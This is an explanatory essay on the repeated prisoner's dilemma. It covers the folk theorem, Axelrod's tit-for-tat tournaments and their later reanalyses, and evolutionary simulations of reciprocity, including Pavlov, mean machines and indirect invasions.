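Aumann sums up the theorem as "Repetition Enables Cooperation", but he calls an outcome "cooperative" if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone, whatever the others did. Permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, because it gives each player 1 point a round, and neither can guarantee more. It is also a subgame perfect equilibrium at every δ.

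Players can enforce many other arrangements by agreeing to defect permanently if anyone departs from the arrangement. The table gives four examples, with each player's average payoff over a long game.

| Arrangement | Row's average | Column's average | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Row defects every other round, Column never does | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
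| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | any |

Taking turns is worse for both players than steady cooperation, but it is possible at a lower δ. Players with a δ of 0.4 are too impatient to cooperate in every round, because each would gain by defecting against a cooperator. They can still take turns, because the player who loses this round gives up only 1 point by cooperating and expects 5 in the next.

The unequal arrangement is the most troubling one. With δ at 0.9, when Column is about to lose a round, going along is worth about 14.2 to Column, while refusing leads to permanent defection, which is worth 10. When both are due to cooperate, going along is worth 15.8 to Column and defecting is worth 14. Column therefore does best to go along every time. Row gets about 40.5 over the whole game, compared with 30 from steady cooperation. As δ approaches 1, Row can make the arrangement even more unequal,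 averaging almost 4⅓ per round while Column averages barely more than 1.

Here Row threatens to punish Column for refusing to be exploited. Two fair-minded players could use the same threat to keep each other cooperating. The careful version of the selfishness claim, that exploiting others pays even in a lasting relationship, is true in this equilibrium but false in the one with steady cooperation, where Row would lose by trying to exploit Column. The theorem therefore supports neither this claim nor the rival claim about never defecting first.

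Aumann says that the theory of repeated games explains altruism, trust, loyalty and revenge by self-interest, without assuming that people consciously calculate. The theory does show that such behaviour is compatible with self-interest. But the theory is also compatible with spite, servility and mutual neglect, so observing any one of these behaviours hardly confirms it.

Adding a little doubt about the other player does not narrow the range of outcomes either. Kreps and his co-authors obtained cooperation in a game of known length by supposing that one player might be committed to tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that, in a long enough two-player game, a small chance of some other kind of irrationality can support almost any outcome the folk theorem allows. Cooperation followed in the earlier model because the doubt was specifically about tit-for-tat.

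Something outside the theorem has to select an equilibrium. Schelling found that people are often good at this when their interests coincide. For example, most people choose 1 when asked to pick the same positive whole number as someone else without communicating, because it stands out. Fairness may also help people select an equilibrium when their interests conflict. Binmore (2006) argues that fairness norms evolved as a device for choosing among the infinitely many efficient equilibria of the repeated game that our ancestors played. Researchers can use computer models to examine which equilibria evolution tends to favour.

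### Punishment by onlookers

In a large group, two people may meet too rarely for the victim of a defection to punish it effectively. Other members can punish it if they practise *indirect reciprocity*, treating a partner according to how that partner has treated others. In Binmore's three-player example, two players chosen at random play the prisoner's dilemma each round while the third watches. Occasionally a player dies and a new one replaces them. By long custom everyone cooperates, and anyone who defects can expect the next opponent to defect in return, whether or not that opponent was the victim.

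Adam now meets Olive, who has just arrived. He cooperates at once because Eve is watching and will punish him if he does not. If Adam and Olive were alone, they could reach many equilibria, including some in which each begins by testing whether the other can be exploited.

Adam is easier to deter from defecting against Olive if Eve would punish him too. Under the standard payoffs, he gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 when he is punished. Suppose an offender regains good treatment by cooperating through one round of punishment, and ignore deaths. In any given round, Adam has a one in three chance of playing Olive and a two in three chance of playing someone. If only Olive would punish him, δ must be at least 6/7 to deter him, but if Eve would too, 3/4 is enough. In a group of a hundred who pair off at random in every round, δ must be about 0.995 if only victims retaliate, which means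 the game must last about 200 rounds on average. If everyone punishes offenders, 2/3 is enough, which means an average of only three rounds.

For this to work, Eve must find out that Adam defected, recognise him later and remember what he did. She and anyone who watches her must also be able to tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment. Suppose the group instead treats every defection as an offence, a rule theorists call *image scoring*. If Eve punishes Adam, she gets 5 in that round, but her next partner defects against her and she gets 0. If she cooperates, she gets 3 in both rounds. She will therefore punish only if δ is at most 2/3, but deterring Adam in a group where everyone plays every round requires δ to be at least 2/3. Both conditions hold only when δ is exactly 2/3, and tit-for-tat has the same problem.

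The group can escape this problem by judging a player's *standing*, so that defecting against an offender does not count as an offence. An observer who sees Eve defect against Adam then also has to know what Adam did before. If people disagree about who started a quarrel, each side may regard its own defections as punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin note that even between two players, the theorem can fail if they cannot see each other's moves and have to infer them from results that depend partly on chance.

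Binmore believes that small human groups have long met these requirements. Binmore (2007) reports in *The Origins of Fair Play* that people in pure hunter-gatherer societies share food on a markedly egalitarian basis but will hoard it in secret if they think they can get away with it. They share mostly because the others would punish them if they didn't. In some of these societies, a person who thinks someone else has too much food may take some of it, and the owner cannot resist if the rest of the group agrees. People constantly and enviously watch who has what, which Binmore thinks would make some of these societies unbearably stifling to live in. Group punishment can also enforce a narrow kind of decency. Binmore observes that members of a comfortable middle-class circle are considerate to one another but not to outsiders, and that they treat members who break the rules as outsiders too.

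Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, objects that because Binmore assumes people are purely self-regarding, he also has to assume very reliable monitoring. Seabright argues that if hunter-gatherers had caught free-riders that reliably, intuitions about justice would have given nobody an advantage, and it would be hard to explain why they evolved. Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, doubts that the folk theorem is the right foundation, because its equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players, so a group that moves away from one may not return to it. Gintis proposes instead that evolution has given people emotions that dispose them to reciprocate and to identify with their own group, even when self-interest would not.

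## Axelrod's tournaments and why tit-for-tat won them

The folk theorem identifies which outcomes can be equilibria, but it doesn't show how well a strategy would do against opponents using various strategies. In 1979 Axelrod held a tournament to find out. He invited specialists, most of whom had published on game theory, to write computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another.

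### The first tournament

Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs, and Axelrod added one that chose its moves at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with the standard payoffs, and the program with the highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each per match, and two that always defected would get 200 each. Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times and averaged the scores.

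Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average of 504 points a match. It was the simplest entry. Many other entrants had tried to improve on it because they knew it had come second in a preliminary tournament.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015; this is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol) includes the full table of scores, which shows that tit-for-tat did not win a single match.

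| Opponent, by author | Tit-for-tat's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Nydegger, Grofman, Shubik, Friedman, Davis (each) | 600 | 600 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi; Stein and Rapoport (each) | 595 | 600 |
| Graaskamp; Downing (each) | 597 | 597 |
| Random | 441 | 442 |
| Anonymous entry | 359 | 362 |
| Feld | 280 | 285 |
| Tullock | 279 | 284 |
| Joss | 225 | 230 |

Tit-for-tat cannot win a match, because it defects only after its opponent has defected. An opponent that defects while tit-for-tat cooperates gains a 5-point lead. It cannot repeat this without first cooperating while tit-for-tat defects, which gives the 5 points back. Tit-for-tat therefore finishes each match either level or exactly 5 points behind. The smaller gaps in the table come from averaging. Scores of 595 for tit-for-tat and 600 for its opponent result if the opponent cooperates for 198 rounds and then defects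 in the last two.

Since tit-for-tat's score is always within 5 points of its opponent's, it does well only when its opponent does well too. Johann Joss's program copied the opponent's last move, like tit-for-tat, except that it defected one time in ten when the opponent had just cooperated. It won twelve of its fourteen matches against other programs and tied the other two, but finished twelfth out of fifteen with an average score of 304.

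Axelrod prints one match between tit-for-tat and Joss's program. Joss's program first defected unprovoked in round 6, and the two programs then took turns retaliating. It defected unprovoked again in round 25, when it was tit-for-tat's turn to retaliate, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Joss's program won by 241 points to 236, but either program would have scored about 600 with a partner that always cooperated.

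The top eight programs were all nice, if programs that defected first only in the last two rounds count as nice. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Each nice program scored about 600 points against each of the other seven and against its own copy, so their ranking depended on their scores against the programs that weren't nice.

Two of the lower-ranked programs, which Axelrod called "kingmakers", largely determined that order. One was Leslie Downing's, which estimated how often its opponent cooperated after each of its own moves and then chose whatever would score best in the long run. It initially assumed that opponents did not respond to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat retaliated promptly and briefly enough for Downing's program to calculate that cooperation would score better, and both ended up with 597 points.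 James Friedman's entry, grim trigger, responded to the early defections by defecting for the rest of the game, and got 207. Against the other kingmaker, Graaskamp's program, tit-for-tat also got 597, while no other nice program got more than 433.

Tit-for-tat's win depended on both Graaskamp's and Downing's programs being in the tournament. If Graaskamp's is removed from the score table, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program wins with an average of 514 to tit-for-tat's 498. If Downing's is removed instead, Nydegger's program wins with 509.

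Axelrod also found three programs that would have won if anyone had entered them. *Tit-for-two-tats*, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have averaged 532 points. Axelrod had sent it to the entrants as a sample. The winner of the preliminary tournament would have averaged 520, and a version of Downing's program with more optimistic initial assumptions 542. Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive, too unforgiving and too pessimistic about their opponents.

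### The second tournament

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on a second tournament, whose entrants had all received Axelrod's analysis of the first. It had 62 entries from six countries, plus the random program. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old computer hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology.

The entrants did not know how long the matches would last. The rules gave each round a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so δ was 0.99654. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds) and used the same five for every pair. Anyone could have entered tit-for-tat, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again.

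The entrants had drawn different lessons from the first tournament. Many chose to be nice and forgiving, and 39 of the 62 programs were nice. Others tried to exploit forgiving programs. David Gladstein's Tester, for example, defected in the first round to see how the opponent would respond. If the opponent ever defected, Tester cooperated once and then played tit-for-tat. If not, it cooperated in rounds 2 and 3 and then defected every other round.

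Tit-for-two-tats never retaliates against Tester, because Tester never defects twice in a row. Over a long match Tester averages about 4 points a round and tit-for-two-tats about 1.5, the same unequal division that the folk theorem allows between an exploiter and a victim. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round 2, Tester cooperates from then on, and tit-for-tat finishes with one point less than steady cooperation would have given it. Tit-for-two-tats would have won the first tournament, but when the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came 24th.

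The exploiters did not do well either. Tester came 46th, and Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer, which usually cooperated for one or two dozen rounds before its first unprovoked defection, came 27th. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen. The exception at the top was Paul Harrington's program, which came eighth.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". Niceness kept it out of unnecessary conflict, retaliation discouraged programs like Tester from exploiting it, and forgiveness allowed cooperation to resume. He argued that clarity helped because opponents could recognise tit-for-tat and see that they could not exploit it. The evidence for clarity is weaker than for the other three. Short programs did no better on average than long ones, and tit-for-tat was easy to recognise partly because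 every entrant had just read about its victory.

Axelrod knew that the result might depend on who had entered, so he constructed six hypothetical tournaments with very different mixtures of the same programs. Tit-for-tat won five and came second in the other. He also simulated a series of future tournaments in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank according to its score. Tit-for-tat led throughout and was still growing fastest after a thousand generations. Harrington's program grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs, but it declined as they died out and was gone by the thousandth generation.

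### Changing the format

Rapoport and colleagues asked whether tit-for-tat would have won the first tournament under other rules. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final slightly more often than any other program, in 42 per cent of cases, but won only 11 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent, and Stein and Rapoport's won 25 per cent. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent.

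This weakens Axelrod's conclusions less than it may appear to. When the finalists are all nice, each gets about 600 points from every match, and a few points at the end decide the winner. The two programs that did best in these finals defected at the end against tit-for-tat. They could do this because they knew the match would last 200 rounds, so the result does not carry over to the second tournament. The reanalysis does show that the format could decide which nice program won.

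Rapoport and his co-authors also questioned the decision to rank programs by points, since most sports rank competitors by matches won. In the first tournament, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and some noise, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to get fewer points.

Axelrod had already answered a similar objection. In 1981 Behr rescored the first tournament by how far each program finished ahead of its opponents. Axelrod replied that players who care only about their relative score are not in a prisoner's dilemma. One player's gain is then the other's loss, and defecting in every round is best whatever the value of δ. That seems right, since such players have different payoffs from those in a prisoner's dilemma, as Alchian may have had at RAND.

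The sizes of the payoffs also matter. Rapoport and colleagues suggest a game in which a lone defector gets 200 points, the victim loses 200, and mutual cooperation is worth only 1 point to each player. A single defection in the last round would cancel everything tit-for-tat had earned from 199 rounds of cooperation. They did not run this version, but they cite simulations by Kretz (2011) in which different payoffs produced different winners.

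### Rerunning the original programs

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the programs from the second survive in Fortran. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, using the same five match lengths. Some programs make random choices, so the results vary between runs.

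Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, which had originally come third, won 31 per cent. It plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems random or very uncooperative. If so, it switches to defection. Axelrod's result was therefore the most likely one, but with different random numbers Borufsen's program could well have won.

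Most of the other programs finished within a few places of their original rank. The main exception was Danny Champion's, which fell from second to twelfth. Its code contained a bug that could carry a count over from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug but cannot tell whether it affected the original result.

Knight has also tried to rerun the first tournament with modern versions of its programs. Grofman's program came first and tit-for-tat came eighth. Without the original code, it is hard to know whether chance or differences in the programs explain the different result.

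The researchers then added newer strategies from an open-source library. Tit-for-tat won 85 per cent of the tournaments with one added strategy and 61 per cent of those with three. In *A new preprint*, Knight takes this as evidence about the original field rather than tit-for-tat's strength, and writes that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake". The original programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves, and many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with something like tit-for-tat, so a few added strategies could not change that environment much.

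When all 209 newer strategies joined the original 63, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the originals, in 16th place, and tit-for-tat came 57th. Computer search methods had trained eleven of the top fifteen strategies, including the winner. The leading strategies cooperated with one another but appear to have exploited weaker opponents. The winner still cooperated in 76 per cent of its moves, compared with a field average of 63 per cent.

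The trained strategies' success was partly to be expected, though, because their developers had trained them against many of the strategies in the same library. Tit-for-tat had similarly benefited from a field full of programs that suited it.

Noise also changed the rankings. With a 1 per cent chance of error, tit-for-tat came 28th in the original field of 63, since a single mistake can set off a long exchange of retaliation. The winning program had originally come 47th. Knight and colleagues point out that this comparison is not entirely fair, because many entrants would have written their programs differently if they had expected errors.

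### Whether the simulated future was the right one

In his review, Binmore sets out two further criticisms of Axelrod's simulation of future tournaments. In 1992 John Nachbar pointed out that Axelrod had inadvertently simulated a game of known length. Every generation used the same five match lengths, so backward induction applied. If every possible strategy had been present at the start, the survivors would never have cooperated.

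Binmore accepts the point but thinks Axelrod's result may stand, because none of the 63 programs exploited the ending. Bruce Linster repeated the simulation with a game that had no end and got similar results.

Linster found that when all 63 programs started with equal shares, tit-for-tat ended up as the most common strategy but made up only a little over a sixth of the population, with the rest a mixture of other survivors. When Linster varied the starting shares systematically, tit-for-tat ended up as the most common only about a quarter of the time, far less often than in Axelrod's six variants.

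Linster also replaced the 63 programs with the 26 simplest strategies, those that need at most two internal states to track the game. From a wide range of starting points, grim trigger, which is nice and retaliatory but unforgiving, ended up with more than half the population.

According to Binmore, Axelrod's later book ignores most of the criticism from game theorists and repeats that tit-for-tat has the essential features of a successful strategy. Axelrod did, however, address some related findings. His own later simulations sometimes produced strategies that started by defecting, but he argued that these would have disappeared in longer runs, after eliminating the opponents they exploited. Wu and Axelrod (1995) added four strategies to the original simulation, including Pavlov, a rival to tit-for-tat, and found that Pavlov did not take over. Binmore replies that this shows only what happens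 from one starting point, and that Pavlov could have taken over from another.

### Which lessons survive

No tournament can test more than a tiny fraction of possible strategies. A two-round game has only 32. For 200 rounds, a strategy must specify about 10¹²⁰ moves, one for every possible history, so there are about 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ strategies. The best available check is to vary the competing strategies as much as possible and see which traits recur among the winners.

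Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested 195 strategies in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They drew 11,400 random fields of 3 to 195 strategies and ran four tournaments with each field, with and without noise and with fixed or uncertain match lengths. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. The researchers revised Axelrod's advice based on the traits of the winners.

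| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Do not be the first to defect | The same, if there is no noise or the game is long |
| Return both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short games and be more generous when there is noise |
| Do not be envious of the other player's score | Be a little envious |
| Do not be too clever | Cleverness is fine |
| | Adapt to the field, and cooperate about as often as the average player |

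The last piece of advice helps explain tit-for-tat's early success. Because it copies each opponent, it cooperates about as often as the field does and is rarely exploited. Tit-for-two-tats leaves too many defections unanswered to match the field's average rate of cooperation.

Of the properties on Axelrod's list, retaliation has held up best. In tournaments of every type, strategies that cooperated more readily after being exploited tended to finish lower. This effect was smallest in noisy matches of fixed length, which fits the advice to be more generous there. Even Binmore, who rejects the rest of the list, accepts that a successful strategy must retaliate, at least in two-player games.

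Later evidence only partly supports the value of niceness. In tournaments with a fixed length and no noise, strategies that cooperated more tended to rank higher, but with noise they tended to rank lower. A strategy can also win without being nice. The strategy that won the field of 272 also came first in a sample tournament that Glynatsi and colleagues describe, where it defected after about 16 per cent of the rounds in which both players had cooperated, something the third-placed strategy never did.

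Axelrod's warning against cleverness no longer holds. The more elaborate programs in 1980 mostly misjudged their opponents, but strategies trained on a large collection of opponents can tell which ones will retaliate. Whether the two careful claims about selfishness and niceness hold therefore depends on the opponents. Never defecting first and responding in kind was close to the best policy against the programs people wrote in 1980, as long as nobody made mistakes. Against a wider range of opponents, the most successful strategies cooperate with those that retaliate and exploit the rest.

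The newer leaders gain points over tit-for-tat by exploiting opponents that always cooperate, which tit-for-tat never does. How long they can keep doing this depends on whether such opponents keep appearing. In Axelrod's simulation, nothing replaced the programs that died out, so Harrington's program eventually ran out of programs to exploit.

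## Computer models of evolution: whether reciprocity lasts

In nature, mutation keeps producing new strategies, including naive ones that others can exploit. Researchers can therefore use models with mutation to study how reciprocity might start among defectors and whether it lasts once it is common.

In these models a strategy is an inherited trait and points stand for offspring. Many use the *replicator dynamics*, a rule under which strategies that score above average become more common.

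### How reciprocity can start

The biologist Robert Trivers set out the basic idea in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). Natural selection can favour helping an unrelated animal, even when this puts the helper at an immediate disadvantage, if the recipient is likely to help in return. It can also work against cheats that take help and give none. Trivers applied the model to fish that clean other fish, to warning calls in birds and to human beings. The act is altruistic only in the short term, because the helper gains over its lifetime. The model makes no assumption about motives.

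Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues in which pairs of nesting flycatchers could help drive an owl away from either of two neighbouring pairs, only one of which had earlier helped them. Of 32 pairs, 30 went to the pair that had helped, 2 stayed at their own nest, and none went to the pair that had not.

In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton restated Trivers's idea as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked which strategies are *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that no rare alternative can displace them once they are common. Unconditional defection is stable in their sense at every δ. With δ at 0.9, defectors score 10 against one another, while a lone tit-for-tat player among them loses the first round and scores 9. Cooperation therefore needs some help to get started among defectors.

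Kinship can provide it, because a gene for cooperating can spread by benefiting copies of itself in relatives. So can clustering. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players have a proportion *p* of their encounters with one another and the rest with defectors. They score 30 with their own kind and 9 with defectors, so they do better than the surrounding population when

30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 10, that is, when *p* > 1/21.

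The calculation assumes that the cluster is too small to affect the defectors' average score. Under this assumption, reciprocators need fewer than one in twenty of their encounters to be with each other. The requirement is one in seven when δ is 2/3 and one in 201 when δ is 0.99.

A cluster of defectors cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players, because defectors score 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against one another, while everyone else scores 30. Axelrod and Hamilton concluded that social evolution has a ratchet, so that reciprocity can replace defection but not the other way round. They also speculated that cooperation would break down when a partnership was about to end. For example, some normally harmless gut bacteria contribute to sepsis when the gut is perforated, which usually means that the host is badly wounded.

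### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

The ratchet works only if nobody makes mistakes. After a single mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round. In a long game they will make more mistakes. Another mistake restores cooperation if the player due to retaliate cooperates instead. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting until the next mistake.

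These two slips are equally likely, so neither steady cooperation nor steady defection has the advantage. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds cooperating, half in alternating revenge and a quarter in mutual defection. That gives each player an average of

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who chose by tossing coins would do exactly as well. The result also follows from a general payoff formula in *Direct Reciprocity*, an online textbook chapter. The average does not depend on how rare the slips are, provided the game is long enough to contain many of them. When slips are rarer, each pattern lasts longer, but the share of the game spent in each stays the same.

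### Generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found two strategies that recover from mistakes. One of them, *generous tit-for-tat*, always returns cooperation but leaves a certain fraction of defections unpunished, chosen at random so that opponents cannot predict which ones.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability *q*, and the payoffs limit how high *q* can be. In a very long game, a player who defects once against this strategy gains 2 points. If the player then cooperates, the partner retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the player loses 3 points if that happens. On average, a single defection therefore brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, which means that *q* can be at most 1/3. Permanent defection is better than cooperation only if *q* is above 1/2, so it doesn't lower this limit. With δ at 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.26 because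 players give less weight to the retaliation.

*Pavlov*, or *win-stay, lose-shift*, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and changes it if the move earned 1 or 0. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, the offender gets 5 and defects again, while the victim gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

The table gives average points per round in a very long game. The first column includes mistakes in one move in a hundred, and the others include none.

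| | With its own kind | Against an unconditional defector | What the defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one in three) | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Pavlov | 2.95 | 0.5 | 3 |

Both strategies do much better than tit-for-tat among their own kind but worse against defectors, so it is harder for them to get established in a population of defectors. With δ at 0.9, a cluster of players who forgive one defection in three would need one in six of their encounters to be with each other to spread, compared with one in 21 for tit-for-tat.

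Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulation followed this pattern. It contained many strategies, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after the opponent cooperated or defected. Strategies close to unconditional defection first drove out the trusting ones. A small group of strict reciprocators then displaced the defectors, and generous players finally displaced the strict ones. Discover, a science magazine, summarised the result as nice guys needing help from some not-so-nice guys, who then disappear. Sigmund told the magazine that he did not want to give the impression that this was the usual outcome.

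In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) added mutation and a wider range of strategies, and Pavlov was unexpectedly successful. One advantage is that it exploits unconditional cooperators. If a Pavlov player defects against one by accident, it gets 5 points, so it keeps defecting. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation, which lets unconditional cooperators multiply and later allows defectors to spread.

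Pavlov is not secure against defectors either. An unconditional defector gets 5 and 1 in alternate rounds against it, an average of 3, which is what each of two Pavlov players gets from cooperating. With δ at 0.9, the defector is slightly ahead, by 31.1 to 30, because the 5 comes first. If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, the defector would average only 2.5, and Pavlov could resist.

The winning strategy also depends on the order of moves. According to *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Pavlov wins only if both players move at once, and generous tit-for-tat wins simulations in which they take turns. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) reviews the research that followed Axelrod and Hamilton and concludes that changing any of the game's many parameters changes the outcome. Claims that evolution favours a particular strategy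 are therefore hard to assess without knowing the model's exact rules.

### Strategies that test for suckers

In Axelrod's 1987 simulations, the strategies that started by defecting, which Binmore calls "mean machines", were thriving at the end of 11 of the 40 runs, each of 50 generations. Axelrod predicted that they would die out. In the 1990s Probst tested this with a very large number of much longer runs and no effective limit on how complicated strategies could become. Tit-for-tat and similar strategies did well at first, but the mean machines prevailed in the long run.

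The simplest mean machine is *tat-for-tit*, which follows the same rule as Pavlov but opens with defection. It keeps defecting until the opponent defects too, then cooperates until the opponent's next defection. Against an unconditional cooperator it gets 5 points every round. Two tat-for-tit players both defect in the first round, so they both cooperate from then on. With δ at 0.9, each scores 28, only 2 points less than a pair that cooperates from the start.

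Tat-for-tit and tit-for-tat score poorly against each other because they fall into a three-round cycle in which each gets 5, 1 and 0 in some order, an average of 2 a round. Either strategy can therefore keep the other out once it is common. A tit-for-tat player would score about 18 in a population of tat-for-tit players, and a tat-for-tit player about 22 in a population of tit-for-tat players. Which strategy prevails depends on the starting point, unless something else disturbs the population.

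Binmore argues that we should not expect nice strategies to win if even a small fraction of suckers keeps arriving, and mutation guarantees that some will. If Probst's result is general, the claim that it pays never to defect first is wrong over the long run. But the result hardly supports the view that relentless selfishness pays, because mean machines cooperate with one another almost all the time. An observer who counted only their moves might mistake them for decent reciprocators, but they exploit partners who cannot or will not retaliate.

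### Why no strategy is safe for ever

Axelrod and Hamilton had proved that no mutant can score higher than tit-for-tat in a population of tit-for-tat players when δ is at least 2/3. Their proof did not exclude mutants that score the same. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum used such mutants to show that, if the future matters enough, no pure strategy (one that makes no random choices) can resist every combination of mutants.

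Their argument uses two mutants. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies the other player, while tit-for-two-tats overlooks a single defection. With δ at 0.9, a tit-for-tat player who meets a suspicious one scores 23.7, because the two take turns defecting. A tit-for-two-tats player scores 27, because it ignores the opening defection and both players cooperate from the second round on. Since tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats both score 30 in all their other encounters, tit-for-two-tats gains ground whenever a few suspicious players are present.

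García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain a more general weakness. A *neutral mutant* is a strategy that does exactly as well as the existing one, so its numbers can rise or fall by chance. If it becomes common, a third strategy may be able to invade, even though it could not have done so without the mutant. García and van Veelen call this an *indirect invasion*. They had earlier proved that when δ is high enough, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be invaded this way.

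The table combines two of their examples into one full cycle, using the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9. The reciprocators always cooperate in the first two rounds, then copy the other player's last move.

| Population | Newcomer | Why the newcomer can spread |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defectors | Suspicious tit-for-tat | It scores 10, like everyone else, so it can become common by chance |
| Defectors and suspicious players | Reciprocators | They score 27 against suspicious players and 8.1 against defectors, which is better than 10 on average once a tenth of the population is suspicious |
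| About nine tenths reciprocators, the rest suspicious players | Unconditional cooperators | They score exactly what reciprocators score against everyone present, so they can become common by chance |
| Reciprocators, unconditional cooperators and a few suspicious players | Unconditional defectors | They score 50 against unconditional cooperators, and outscore everyone once about 40 per cent of the population cooperates unconditionally |

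The defectors then multiply until they run out of naive partners. If hardly any reciprocators are left by then, the population returns to its starting state. If only defectors and reciprocators remain, and more than about 13 per cent are reciprocators, cooperation recovers until chance weakens it again.

Reciprocity fails here because it has eliminated defection. When nobody defects, players who would retaliate act the same as players who never would, so selection does not preserve the ability to retaliate.

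García and van Veelen tested the theory in simulated populations of up to about 1,000 players. Each player followed a program with no size limit, and mutations could add, delete or rewire parts of it. The simulations used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 with δ at 0.75, and started with only defectors. Average payoffs rose and fell with the level of cooperation. Large populations spent nearly all their time at or close to a Nash equilibrium, as the folk theorem suggests, but never settled at one. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the moves between equilibria in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

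More intelligent strategies would not escape the cycle, because the theorem covers every possible deterministic strategy, including those no computer could run. Cooperation can still prevail most of the time. How long it lasts depends on which mutants appear and how often, and García and van Veelen think researchers should pay more attention to this than to the sophistication of strategies. Their result also qualifies Probst's, because no particular mean machine is permanently safe, even though mean machines may be common over long periods.

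Neutral mutants rely on exact ties in payoff, and mistakes break those ties. When players sometimes defect by accident, a reciprocator and an unconditional cooperator behave differently, so selection can favour one over the other. This helps some cooperative strategies last, but it does not end the cycles. Lindgren found them in 1991 in simulations with mistakes, among strategies that remembered up to five moves, although some runs took up to 90,000 generations to show them. Many earlier simulations that reported that reciprocity won may have stopped too soon.

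### When cooperation comes in degrees

All these models allow only two moves, but people can usually help a little or a lot. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue that this difference undermines the standard account of how reciprocity evolved. In their game, two players each receive an endowment in every interaction. The first can give any part of it to the second, who can then give any part of theirs to the first. The recipient gets twice the amount given, so two players who give everything both end up with twice what they started with.

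A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's latest gift. *Escalators* give more than they received when they can, and two escalators playing each other soon reach full cooperation. *De-escalators* give less, and two of them end up giving nothing. *Ambiguous* reciprocators give more than they received after a small gift and less after a large one, and two of them settle somewhere in between.

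Efferson and colleagues simulated populations of 40 groups of 24, in which pairs from the same group interacted 100 times. Cooperation evolved and lasted under a wide range of conditions when the model excluded ambiguous strategies. When the model allowed them, cooperation often appeared but never lasted. Increasing the number of interactions tenfold or multiplying gifts by four instead of two made little or no difference.

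An example shows how the collapse can begin. Suppose an ambiguous player gives 20 per cent of the endowment after receiving nothing, 80 per cent after receiving everything, and proportionate amounts in between. One escalator gives 30 per cent after receiving nothing, and another gives 80 per cent. Both give everything to a fully generous partner, so in a population of escalators they behave identically and each earns 2 endowments per interaction. Over a long series of interactions, the ambiguous player averages about 1.86 per interaction against the stricter escalator, which is less than escalators earn with each other, but 2.14 against the softer one, which is more.

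While everyone is generous, the two escalators do almost equally well, so their numbers drift. Once soft escalators are common, ambiguous players invade, and de-escalators then replace the ambiguous players. García and van Veelen describe a similar process, in which a population loses its defences because it has not had to use them. Very little drift is needed here, because a vulnerable response rule can differ only slightly from a safe one.

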